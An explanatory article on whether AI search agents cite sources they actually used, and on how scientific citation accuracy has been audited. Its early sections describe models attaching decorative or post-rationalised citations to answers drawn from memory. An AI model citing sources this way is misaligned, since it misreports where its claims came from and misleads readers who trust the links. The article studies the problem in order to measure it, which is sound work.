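# Measuring whether AI search agents cite their sources faithfully or for show

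## What a citation in an AI answer promises

A search-augmented model is a language model that retrieves documents, usually web pages, and writes an answer from them, a technique engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search agent also decides what to search for and what to read, over several steps. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can work this way, and they attach citations, which are numbers or links that connect part of the answer to a page. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined the July 2025 versions of nine such assistants, and all nine put references in the running text.

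A citation is meant to let a reader check the answer against its source. It can fail because the cited page does not support the sentence. It can also fail, less visibly, when the page supports the sentence but did not influence the model in writing it.

### From question to cited answer

Google's documentation for Gemini developers gives an example in which a user asks who won Euro 2024, the football tournament. The model determines whether a search would improve the answer and writes a query, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". It processes the results and writes two sentences. The first says that Spain beat England 2-1 in the final and links to an Al Jazeera page. The second says that the win was Spain's record fourth European title and links to UEFA's own site. Each link has a short record containing the page's address, its title, and the positions in the answer where the cited text begins and ends.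 The record has no field for what the model took from the page. A model whose training data run past July 2024 may well also have the result in its parametric memory, which is the information retained from training rather than read in retrieved documents.

Research set-ups do the same on a smaller scale. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each question, a keyword search fetched 30 passages, a second program re-ranked them, and the top five went to Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. Such a model reads the question and passages as a single text and continues it token by token. Its training also influences each token, and nothing forces the answer to come from the passages.

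### How readers take it

Google's documentation recommends citations to "build user trust". Anthropic (2025) promised more when it launched a citation feature for its Claude models. It said the citations would refer to "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses", which is a claim about where the answer came from. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), anyone who sees a correct answer followed by a citation naturally assumes the same thing, that the model found the fact in the source, wrote the answer from it, and cited the source for that reason.

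Readers trust an AI answer more when it has citations, even if the cited sources played no part in producing it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate the replies, which came with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the links were randomly taken from other people's questions, though random links earned less trust than relevant ones. Five links raised trust no more than one. The relevant links were the top Google results for ChatGPT's finished reply, so no link in the experiment could have shaped the answer it appeared with.

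### Existence, support and use

A claim–citation pair is one factual statement and one source cited for it. An auditor can ask three questions about any such pair. Does the source exist? Does it support the claim? Did the model use it?

A fabricated citation points to a work or page that does not exist. The risk is greatest when a model has no search tool, as with some systems in *ExpertQA* (2023), which had to produce web addresses from what they had learned in training. Wallat and colleagues consider fabricated citations relatively easy to spot, and they found none in Command R+'s answers, where the model only had to choose from five numbered passages.

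Support, also called citation correctness in the literature, means that the cited source, read on its own, backs the claim. The standard test, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), is whether an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the sentence being checked. In the paper's example, a chatbot replies that George Harrison "was 25 years old" when his first solo album came out. An auditor first has to write the reply out in full, because "he was 25 years old" cannot be tested on its own. The source paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader who does the subtraction will affirm the sentence, so the paragraph supports it. The test doesn't check whether the source is right, so a fully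 supported claim can still be false.

Use means that the source causally influenced the claim the model wrote. Testing for it requires some knowledge of the model, which testing for support does not. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) built their terminology on this difference in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution compares the content of a claim with the content of a source, so the result is the same whichever model wrote the claim. Contributive attribution measures how much a source mattered to a particular model's output by comparing that output with what the model would have produced without the source. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. On one of their measures, a source contributed if the model would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres" without it, because that answer no longer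 backs the original claim. If the model would have answered 3,475,000 metres, the source did not contribute. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data only. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, apply the terms to retrieved passages, where corroborative attribution corresponds to support and contributive attribution to use.

### The faithful citation, and three ways to miss it

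Wallat and colleagues put the pieces together in a definition. Let A be the set of documents that the model retrieved as context, s a statement in the answer, and c the underlying claim, spelled out in full. A citation that ties s to a document a is a faithful citation if:

- a belongs to A;
- a supports c;
- a had a causal influence on c.

The opening condition excludes fabricated pages. It also excludes real pages that some other program found after the model had finished.

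Their running example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?". The model has the answer, Berlin, in parametric memory. It writes "Berlin is Germany's capital" every time, but the retrieved material and how the model reaches the answer vary.

In the faithful case, the model takes its answer from a retrieved page that gives Berlin as the capital, and cites that page. In the related but unsupporting case, the model cites a page about Bonn no longer being the capital, which contributed to the answer but does not mention Berlin. In the correct but unused case, the model answers from memory and then cites the Berlin page because it agrees. This is called a post-rationalised citation. In the wrong case, the retrieved page gives Bonn as the capital, but the model answers Berlin and adds a citation that cannot support it. Wallat and colleagues add a variant in which the model cites a page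 about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

| Case | Content of the cited page | Support | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Berlin is the capital | Yes | Yes |
| Related but unsupporting | Bonn is no longer the capital | No | Yes |
| Correct but unused | Berlin is the capital | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Bonn is the capital | No | No |

A faithful citation and a correct but unused one look the same, so nobody can tell them apart even by carefully reading the answer and the cited page.

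Use is also harder to define than the table suggests. When the model's memory and the page agree, the model would answer "Berlin" with or without the page, so a test that removes the page would count it as unused even if the model had drawn on it. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by arguing that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement from another source, such as a second page or its own memory. An outsider cannot see which source the model used, and they left that condition for later work. They tested another condition, that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. Command R+ often violated it, citing up to 57% of the documents in which they had planted its own words.

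A decorative citation is attached to give the appearance of support, whether or not the source backs the claim. The term describes why the citation is there, so it does not match any single row of the table. A faithful citation is never decorative. The page about Bonn is a poor choice of citation, but it is not decorative either, because it informed the answer. The correct but unused citation may or may not be decorative. If a shared word was enough for the model to attach the page, the citation is decorative and supports the claim only by luck. If the model compared its claim with the page and would have dropped the link on finding a conflict, the citation is post-rationalised but still served as a check on the claim. Some wrong citations are decorative, like the nightlife page, and others are slips, as when a model takes a fact from one passage and prints the number of another.

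None of this requires an intention to deceive. Van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to see what made it add a citation to a one-fact answer. The decision relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, and the model's internal representation of the answer was not a decisive factor. They studied one model and very simple questions, so the finding may not apply to today's large agents, but it shows how a model can produce decorative citations by word-matching alone.

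### Citing while writing, and citing afterwards

Some systems produce the citation together with the sentence, while others write first and look for sources later. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches.

*Attributed Question Answering* (2022) describes the second approach in its purest form. A language model answers the question without any search. The system then combines the question and answer into one search query, retrieves passages, and picks the highest-scoring passage that contains the answer. The answer is complete before the system retrieves any source, so the source cannot have caused it. Wallat and colleagues call such citations "unfaithful to the model by design". They also apply the phrase to systems in which the model reads documents and writes an answer without citations, and a new search then supplies them.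 That search may return a page the model did read, but the citation still records a match between two texts and would be the same if the model had never opened the page.

Citing while writing allows for faithful citation but doesn't guarantee it. Abbas and colleagues estimate that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the checkable claims in their tests came from the model's memory, depending on the model. In all but the two smallest models, nearly all of those claims still carried a citation. Commercial systems don't always cite while writing. Anthropic's Research agent uses a citation sub-agent separate from the lead agent and the search sub-agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

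Citing afterwards has practical advantages. On one standard set of questions, the more advanced of Saxena and colleagues' after-the-fact methods recovered 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. Human graders also found the after-the-fact methods right more often (78% of answers against 69%). Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work in general, and citing while writing where precision matters most. But their comparison measures citation quality only by existence or support, so the recommendation depends on the assumption that use does not matter.

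### Does use matter once support is established?

A reader who wants to check a claim arguably doesn't need the citation to show where the model got it. The reader can open the page, find the sentence and judge whether the page is reliable. Rashkin and colleagues' test requires nothing more than this. People also add citations afterwards, and a historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for it has done nothing wrong. A search made only to find support may well turn up a better page than the one the model read.

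Wallat and colleagues consider a different reader, who judges the answer by its sources. This reader sees a link to a medical journal and infers that the claim came from the journal. If the claim came from the model's parametric memory, it is only as reliable as that memory, and the journal's name gives it undeserved credibility. Most readers seem to be more like this one. Ding and colleagues' participants checked the links on 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, twelve students who had to judge whether answers were accurate clicked on references about 12% of the time with the system they checked most. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports no evidence that participants noticed invalid references, even though those who saw references spent longer on the task. Participants in these paid or supervised exercises had little at stake, and people with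 more at stake, such as a lawyer with a filing due, might check more.

Abbas and colleagues argue that the checking reader loses something as well. A system that settles on a claim and then looks for a page that agrees will produce agreement by construction. Put in terms of probability, the discovery of an agreeing page is evidence for a claim only to the extent that

P(system finds an agreeing page | claim true) / P(system finds an agreeing page | claim false)

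is greater than 1. On a web where some page agrees with almost anything, the ratio can sit close to 1. This seems right about the bare fact that a link exists, and less right about a reader who opens the link. A clinical guideline that lists a drug interaction is good evidence of the interaction, however the reader came to it. What a search for agreement hides is the pages that disagreed. And a model that really does write from its sources can also pass over the ones that disagree, so establishing use would not fully cure the problem.

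Wallat and colleagues propose that a claim from the model's memory should carry either no citation or an explicit label such as "model memory". Omitting the citation would take a useful link away from a reader who wants to check the claim. Labels that distinguish "drawn from this page" from "confirmed by this page" would serve both that reader and one who wants to know where the claim came from, provided the system could determine which label applied.

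### How models learn to cite

Much of a model's citing behaviour comes from training done after it has learned to predict text. In preference training, people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the preferred kind more often, often using a second model that learns to predict their choices. Worledge and colleagues list two early search-augmented systems trained this way, OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite. For GopherCite, people judged how well quoted passages supported the answers. Training on checkable rewards replaces human judgment with an automatic check. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe its use for search agents, which are rewarded for correct answers. Neither a rater's approval nor a correct answer shows whether the model used the page it cites.

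## How scientific citations are audited, and what the audits found

Long before AI systems produced citations, researchers were checking whether the references in scientific papers support the claims they are cited for. De Lacey, Record and Wade published what was probably the first such study, *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?*, in 1985. Dozens have followed, most of them in medicine. Researchers in this field call a reference that does not support its claim a "quotation error", whether or not the sentence contains quotation marks. A "citation error" is a mistake in the reference itself, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number. A quotation in their sense is one use of a source at one place in a text, so it corresponds to a claim–citation pair.

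### How an audit works

An auditor picks some journals and draws references at random from their articles' reference lists, but the choice of journals is rarely random. In *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) collected 15 audits intended to represent medicine or one of its specialties, and only one of them used randomly chosen journals.

The auditor then finds the sentences that cite each reference and obtains the full source. Some sources can't be obtained, as with four of the 117 references in an audit of burns journals. Reviewers of this literature exclude these references from the total instead of counting them as errors.

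Next, two people, usually specialists in the subject, independently compare the sentence with the source. Each decides whether the source supports the claim and, if it doesn't, how serious the mismatch is. They discuss any disagreements until they reach a consensus. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) describes a 2021 audit in which Pavlovic and colleagues checked 7,438 citations of 27 well-known biomedical papers that members of their own team had written. When three reviewers suspected an error, they also consulted the cited paper's first author. The audit found an error rate of 9.2%.

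Having two raters also shows how far the verdict depends on who is judging. In the audits where Mogull found the figure, raters agreed on 83% to 90% of cases. That overstates their agreement, because most citations are fine and two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck. Auditors therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose each rater passes 80% of citations and they agree on 88%. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them, so kappa is 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.63.

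Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 audits in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. Seven reported kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. It averaged 0.73 (range 0.61 to 0.96), which is good by the usual convention. But their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), included one study, of surgical journals, that reported kappa separately for minor errors, where it was 0.26. Raters agree much less about small distortions than about whether a source has nothing to do with a claim.

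Some of the leniency is deliberate. Jergas and Baethge give the example of a sentence that says psychiatrists have long debated some question and cites a few references. Read strictly, the sentence needs a source that documents the debate. In an audit of his own, Baethge accepted such citations if the references were examples of people debating, and most other auditors seem to have done the same.

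### Major, minor and secondary errors

De Lacey and colleagues sorted errors by severity, and nearly all later auditors have used their scheme. A major error is a quotation "seriously misrepresenting or bearing no resemblance to the original source". One of their examples is a claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. The sources cited for this claim did not mention the syndrome.

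Mogull divides major errors into three kinds and gives a case of each:

- The source is about something else. One author cited an article for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the article dealt only with treatment.
- The source is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim. An anatomy paper credited Victor with a classification of muscle shapes in the heart's left ventricle. Victor's article was about the right ventricle and had no such classification.
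- The source contradicts the claim. Authors reassured readers that the average blood levels in their human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure. They cited a study of lead poisoning in rats whose kidneys stayed damaged after their blood lead had returned to normal.

A minor error misleads the reader without destroying the meaning of the source. De Lacey and colleagues found a paper that referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Overgeneralisation is also usually counted as minor. In one of Mogull's examples, a paper reported that a study had found no association between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer, when the study had looked only at breast cancer. A reader interested in lung cancer might not call that minor, which helps explain why raters disagree about such cases.

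A secondary error, also called an indirect, empty or lazy citation, points to a source that took the information from somewhere else. *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals* gives a typical example. A paper cited a review by Rose and Caron as demonstrating that phytoplankton can bloom where extreme cold persists all year, but the review credited that finding to an earlier article. Baethge and Jergas list the objections to this practice: readers don't find the claim in its original form, the wrong people get the credit, and secondary quotations are often inaccurate.

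Yet a secondary citation can pass the previous section's test, in which a reader affirms "According to P, s", because the review does contain the claim. Mogull therefore counts secondary citations separately, since nobody traced the information further to see if it was right. Other auditors have counted them as minor errors or left them out, so two audits with the same total can differ in what they counted.

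### The error rate in medicine

The 46 studies in Baethge and Jergas's meta-analysis come from 14 countries and cover about 32,000 quotations published between 1984 and 2022.

| Type of error | Studies | Average rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
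| Secondary | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

About one quotation in six is wrong in some way, and about one in twelve has no support in its source. The lower rows don't add up to the top row because they draw on different sets of studies and because some auditors had already counted secondary citations as minor errors.

The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average, while the prediction interval shows where the result of one more audit would probably fall. The prediction interval runs from 5% to 46%, which is so wide that the average is a poor guide to any particular journal. Some of this spread seems to reflect real differences between journals. Mogull compares two audits of orthopaedic journals, with samples from 2007–8 and 2009, that found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. Two journals appeared in both samples, and their rates barely changed (22.8% and 20.0%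 in one, 15.8% and 16.2% in the other), so the gap between the audits may have come from the other journals. Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for journals with a higher impact factor to have fewer errors, so a journal's prestige helps little in predicting its error rate.

The audits also found no improvement over time, but they could not reliably detect a slow change in either direction. The trend line is almost flat, and its confidence interval would take an error rate of 17% in 1984 to anywhere between about 6% and about 30% by 2022.

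These errors also occur in sentences that matter to the citing paper's message. In an earlier audit of psychiatric papers, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be of high importance to that message and 74% to be of intermediate importance.

### Counting references or counting quotations

Jergas and Baethge's 2015 review put the total error rate at 25.4%, 50% higher than the rate they published ten years later. The rates differ because the two reviews counted differently, not because authors had improved.

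Auditors usually draw their sample from the reference list at the end of an article. But an author may cite the same reference in several sentences, and any of those sentences can be wrong. Suppose an article has 10 references, cites them in 16 places, and gets 4 of the 16 wrong:

errors per quotation = 4 / 16 = 25%

errors per reference = 4 / 10 = 40%

The lower line divides a number of sentences by a number of sources, so it isn't a true percentage. Mogull mentions a dermatology audit in which authors had cited a single reference 13 times. If all 13 sentences had been wrong, that reference would have had an error rate of 1,300%.

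The choice of denominator greatly changes the error rates in real audits. Davids and colleagues found 136 errors in paediatric orthopaedic papers, a rate of 68% when divided by the 200 references they sampled and 34.2% when divided by the 398 quotations they read. Mogull's 15 audits found 804 errors in total, a rate of 24.1% when divided by the 3,337 references and 14.5% when divided by the 5,535 quotations.

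Many auditors did not report how many quotations they read, so part of Mogull's larger total is an estimate. He calculated from four audits that authors cite each reference 1.66 times on average, then multiplied the number of references by that figure. In 2025 Baethge and Jergas did the same for 22 of their 46 studies, using an average of 1.56. When they applied this correction to the 28 studies from their 2015 review, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

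The correction may go too far. It is right only if auditors counted the errors in every quotation of a reference, and Mogull found that many had not. Of the ten audits he had to adjust, several recorded only the worst error for each reference, one recorded only the mildest and one looked only at the first mention. If an auditor judged one sentence per reference, the number of references was already the right denominator, and multiplying it by 1.6 makes the error rate too low. Consistent with this, Baethge and Jergas got 12.7% for the studies with an estimated denominator and 21.5% for the rest, though the gap between the two groups could have other causes. They also describe their method as conservative. One in six is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

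*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) misquotes the 25.4% as the share of medical articles that contain a quotation error. It was a rate per reference. As with the "42 patients", the number is right but is used to count the wrong thing. The two rates can be far apart. If an article has 50 references and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, only about one article in 200 will have no errors.

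Baethge and Jergas advise future auditors to check every quotation of each reference they sample, or at least to report how many they checked. They also recommend using two independent raters and letting them record more than one error per quotation.

### Other sciences

Auditors outside medicine have found similar rates. For *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, Smith and Cumberledge (2020) checked 250 random citations. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* reports that these came from Nature, Science and three other leading journals. Cobb and colleagues (2024) checked claims in 89 psychology articles, and both *Telephone Games* and Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, report the results. Audits in ecology include one by Todd and colleagues, which *MyCites* describes, and the one that caught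 the Rose and Caron citation. Cumberledge and Smith later audited history journals with Riley, and The College Fix covered that study in *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*.

| Field | Citations checked | Clearly unsupported | All problems | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 250 | 12.9% | 25% | Smith and Cumberledge; Times Higher Education |
| Psychology | 3,347 | 9.5% | about 19%, including missing nuance | *Telephone Games*; Chen and colleagues |
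| Ecology | 306 | 7.2% | about 24%, including ambiguous and secondary citations | *MyCites*; Jergas and Baethge |
| Ecology, citations of reviews only | 334 | 15% | 37%, including secondary citations | *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals* |
| History, five journals | not given | not given | 24% | The College Fix |

The figures in the "clearly unsupported" column are all fairly close to the 8% for major errors in medicine. The totals vary more because they depend on what the auditors chose to include. For example, the ecologists who looked only at citations of review articles were bound to find many secondary citations.

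Wakeling and colleagues emailed 127,928 researchers, showed each a real passage that cited their work, and received 2,648 replies. Of these, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, which Wakeling and colleagues treat as a quotation error rate. This is close to the 16.9% from medicine, but the rate depends on the survey question. When asked whether their article supported the statement, 8.1% of the same respondents said that it was unrelated or contradicted the statement, and another 29.5% said that it gave only partial support. The error rate is therefore 8% if partial support is acceptable and 38% if it counts as an error. Many respondents were lenient about citations of their own work, since 44% of those who thought the citation oversimplified their article still called it appropriate.

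Wakeling and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines and suggest that earlier audits disagree mainly because auditors apply different standards. The survey shows how much standards matter, but it is weaker evidence that disciplines are alike, because it included only 98 engineers and 156 respondents from the social sciences and humanities, and only 2% of the people invited took part.

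### Annotated collections and automated checks

Few human audits cover more than a few hundred citations, because reading sources takes time. Sarol, Ming and colleagues built a public collection that researchers can use to train and test software that checks citations. Five life-science students labelled 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited biomedical papers. For each citation, they marked the passage in the citing paper and up to five relevant passages in the source, and chose one of eight labels. Seven of the labels divide the major and minor errors more finely. The eighth is new and covers citations where a reader can't tell which part of the sentence the reference belongs to, as often happens with clusters such as "[2–5]". If two labels fitted, the students chose the more serious one.

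The students labelled 39% of the citations as errors, far more than in most audits. Their wider definitions probably explain some of this, since they applied the secondary label to any source that credited another work, even if it wasn't a review. The labels are also not very reliable. Kappa was 0.96 for identifying the citing passage but only 0.31 for its accuracy, although the students later reconciled or double-checked their labels. In *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Abernethy (2024) assembled another collection, which has expert labels and includes articles from outside medicine. They found that OpenAI's models could detect wrong citations in it without special training. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) provides another public sample.

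Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, then tried to automate the audit. Their best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught 25% of the known errors when given the whole source, and 51% when a search program first picked out the five most relevant sentences. They ran this second version on 2,898 new citations, and it flagged 34%.

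That doesn't mean that 34% were wrong. A checker that misses errors and also raises false alarms will flag a share

flagged = (share of errors caught × true error rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true error rate)).

With 51% of errors caught, a false-alarm rate of 10% would imply that about 58% of the citations were wrong, while a false-alarm rate of 30% would imply about 18%. The result is therefore compatible with almost any error rate the human audits have found. The model dates from 2024 and current ones may well do better, but the same arithmetic applies to any imperfect checker.

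Chen and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with about 13 million pairs of sentences. Each pair matched a sentence reporting a cited finding with the most similar sentence in the cited paper. A trained model scored the pairs from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Because the method always picks the best match, the score is an upper bound on how faithful the citation is. It doesn't translate into an error rate, and it can be generous. One of their examples of high fidelity, with a score of 4.1, is a paper saying that exposure to music before birth "might prevent" autistic traits, when the source had reported only an association. Some authors surveyed by Wakeling and colleagues complained of this kind of change.

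Checking whether references exist is easier to automate. Topaz and colleagues ran 97.1 million references from biomedical papers through an automated system and found 4,046 to works that don't exist, about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Even so, real sources that don't support the claim are still far more common in science than invented ones.

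### What the audits miss

Audits check existing citations, so they can't find missing ones, and none of the 46 studies in the 2025 meta-analysis measured these. Sometimes an author gives no source for a statement that needs one, which an auditor could count by checking the text sentence by sentence. An author can also leave out relevant work, such as an earlier paper with the same result or one with the opposite result. To catch that, an auditor would have to know the whole literature, and *Beware ‘persuasive communication devices’ when writing and reading scientific articles* concludes that estimating its frequency is probably impossible. Several authors who replied to Wakeling and colleagues considered leaving out relevant work the worse offence. They were especially annoyed by papers that claimed to be first and didn't cite the work that would have disproved the claim.

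A paper can therefore pass an audit even if its sources are bad or its choice of them is one-sided. Jergas and Baethge mention a Danish study of the joke papers that the British Medical Journal prints at Christmas. It found that a third of the citations of one obviously absurd paper treated that paper as serious science. In an audit, an accurate summary of the paper's findings would count as a correct quotation.

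Finally, an audit checks whether a source supports the claim, which can't establish whether the author read the source. Several auditors have said they suspect that nobody opened the source when a citation contains a major error. But an author can also copy a correct citation from another paper's reference list without reading the source, and an audit would give no reason to suspect it.

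## Why scientists cite sources that do not support them

The simplest explanation for an unsupported citation is that the author copied the reference from someone else's list without reading the source. Audits can't confirm this, but misprints provide some evidence.

### References copied from other papers

Authors who mistype a reference independently will mostly make different mistakes, so if many papers contain the same mistake, most of their authors probably copied it. *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2002) uses this idea to estimate how many of the people who cite a paper have read it.

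Their main example is a celebrated 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had 4,301 citations in a large database by late 2002. Of these, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page number or year. But there were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. If T is the total number of misprints and D the number of distinct ones, then T − D = 151 citations repeated a mistake that someone else had already made. Simkin and Roychowdhury give the other 45 authors the benefit of the doubt and count them as readers. The share of readers, R, is then

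R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23.

This estimate covers only authors who printed a wrong reference. To extend it to everyone, Simkin and Roychowdhury assume that authors copy wrong references as often as correct ones. The 45 original misprints led to 151 copies, or about 3.4 each. A correct reference taken from the paper itself should also have led to about 3.4 copies, so one citer in 4.4 would be a reader, which is 23% again. Correcting for people who add a new misprint while copying lowers the estimate to 22%.

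*Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) estimates what share of the scientists who cited each of twelve well-known physics papers had read it. The estimates run from 11% to 58%. If the true share is the same for all twelve, it is probably about 20%, and there is a 95% chance that it is below 34%.

Critics objected that some misprints are easy to make, so different authors could make the same one by chance. The 2002 paper puts the chance of an accidental repeat at one in 10,000, which is far too low, since there are only 36 ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong. But the argument still holds, because with about 50 likely misprints, chance would produce any particular one about four times in 196, not 78 times. Another objection was that authors repeat their own mistakes from paper to paper. Allowing for this raises the estimate for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from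 23% to 29%. The database also introduces errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the misprinted citations in the original articles, 16 were correct.

The most serious objection is that an author may copy a reference and still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that, before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone who had read the paper had little reason to copy. They also argue that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. The first argument assumes that authors had the paper in front of them when they compiled their references. A physicist who had read a famous paper years earlier could easily have taken the page number from a recent article. By 2011 Simkin and Roychowdhury conceded that non-reading "cannot be rigorously proved" and defended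 it as the simplest explanation. They also define readers broadly, including anyone who took the reference from a trusted source such as a well-kept database. The misprints are therefore good evidence of where authors got their references, but they are much less reliable for judging what authors had read.

Repeated wording is stronger evidence of copying than a repeated page number. *Theory of citing* describes Hoerman and Nowicke's study of a passage by Ortega that two sociologists, Cole and Cole, had quoted with three distortions that changed its meaning. Seven later papers cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Those six almost certainly didn't take the words from Ortega's book, though seven papers are too few to give a general rate. Broadus examined a larger sample of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a work whose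 title that book had got wrong. The wrong title reappeared in 34 of them (23%). That is a minimum for copying, because authors who copied the reference from somewhere with the right title aren't counted.

All these estimates come from famous works, because only works with hundreds or thousands of citations collect enough misprints to count. Simkin and Roychowdhury's model implies that people are more likely to read an obscure paper before citing it, and that when a paper has ten citations, about four of the people citing it have read it.

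If scientists make citation errors because they haven't read their sources, citations should be more accurate when the source is easy to get and understand. In their matched pairs of sentences, Chen and colleagues found higher fidelity scores when the source was free to read, recent, in the citing author's own field, or written by the citing author. Scores were lower when the citing paper's first author was more senior, perhaps because senior researchers rely more on memory. These correlations come from observational data, so they are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

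### How chains of citations turn a claim into a fact

An author who doesn't read the original study has to rely on someone else's account of it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one claim through the medical literature to see what happens when many authors do this. The claim is that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used for it. He then drew a network with papers as points and citations as links.

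Ten of the papers had experimental data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the rest, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. The neglect depended on what a paper found rather than who wrote it. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones, one of which it never cited again.

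Greenberg's second category is amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that have no data on it, such as reviews. To measure it, he counted citation paths, the chains of citations from one paper to another. A new paper that cites a well-connected review adds a path for every chain that already starts at the review, so paths multiply much faster than citations. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths. A reader following the references would have seen the claim repeated many times without finding new evidence.

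The third category, invention, covers several ways of creating a fact through citation:

- In citation diversion, an author cites a paper but changes its meaning. One study had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.
- In citation transmutation, a hypothesis becomes a fact. One paper stated that the protein appears before other signs of the disease, and cited a paper which had said only that the deposits "may represent early changes".
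- A dead-end citation leads to a paper that doesn't discuss the claim. Of the 37 citations given for the idea that the protein appears first, nine were of this kind.
- In back-door invention, authors cite conference abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed papers. Greenberg found 17 such citations.
- In title invention, a paper's title announces an experimental result that the paper doesn't contain.

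Auditors who check one claim–citation pair at a time would catch most inventions and would count a dead-end citation as a major error. They would see amplification only as a series of secondary citations, if they counted those at all. They would miss citation bias entirely, as they miss other omissions. Greenberg tested how much this bias mattered by adding the missing citations in a simulation, so that every supportive statement also cited the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities, using a method similar to how search engines rank pages.

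The network shows which papers were cited, but not the motive that the word "bias" suggests. Greenberg notes that authors rarely have more to say about an experiment that found nothing, and that many may not have known of the critical papers because no review mentioned them. He thinks the claim may have spread as an information cascade, in which people do better by accepting the prevailing view than by trusting their private information. Scientists also had something to gain. Of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained that discussed the claim, eight contained citation bias or invention. He did no experiments of his own, so his study doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

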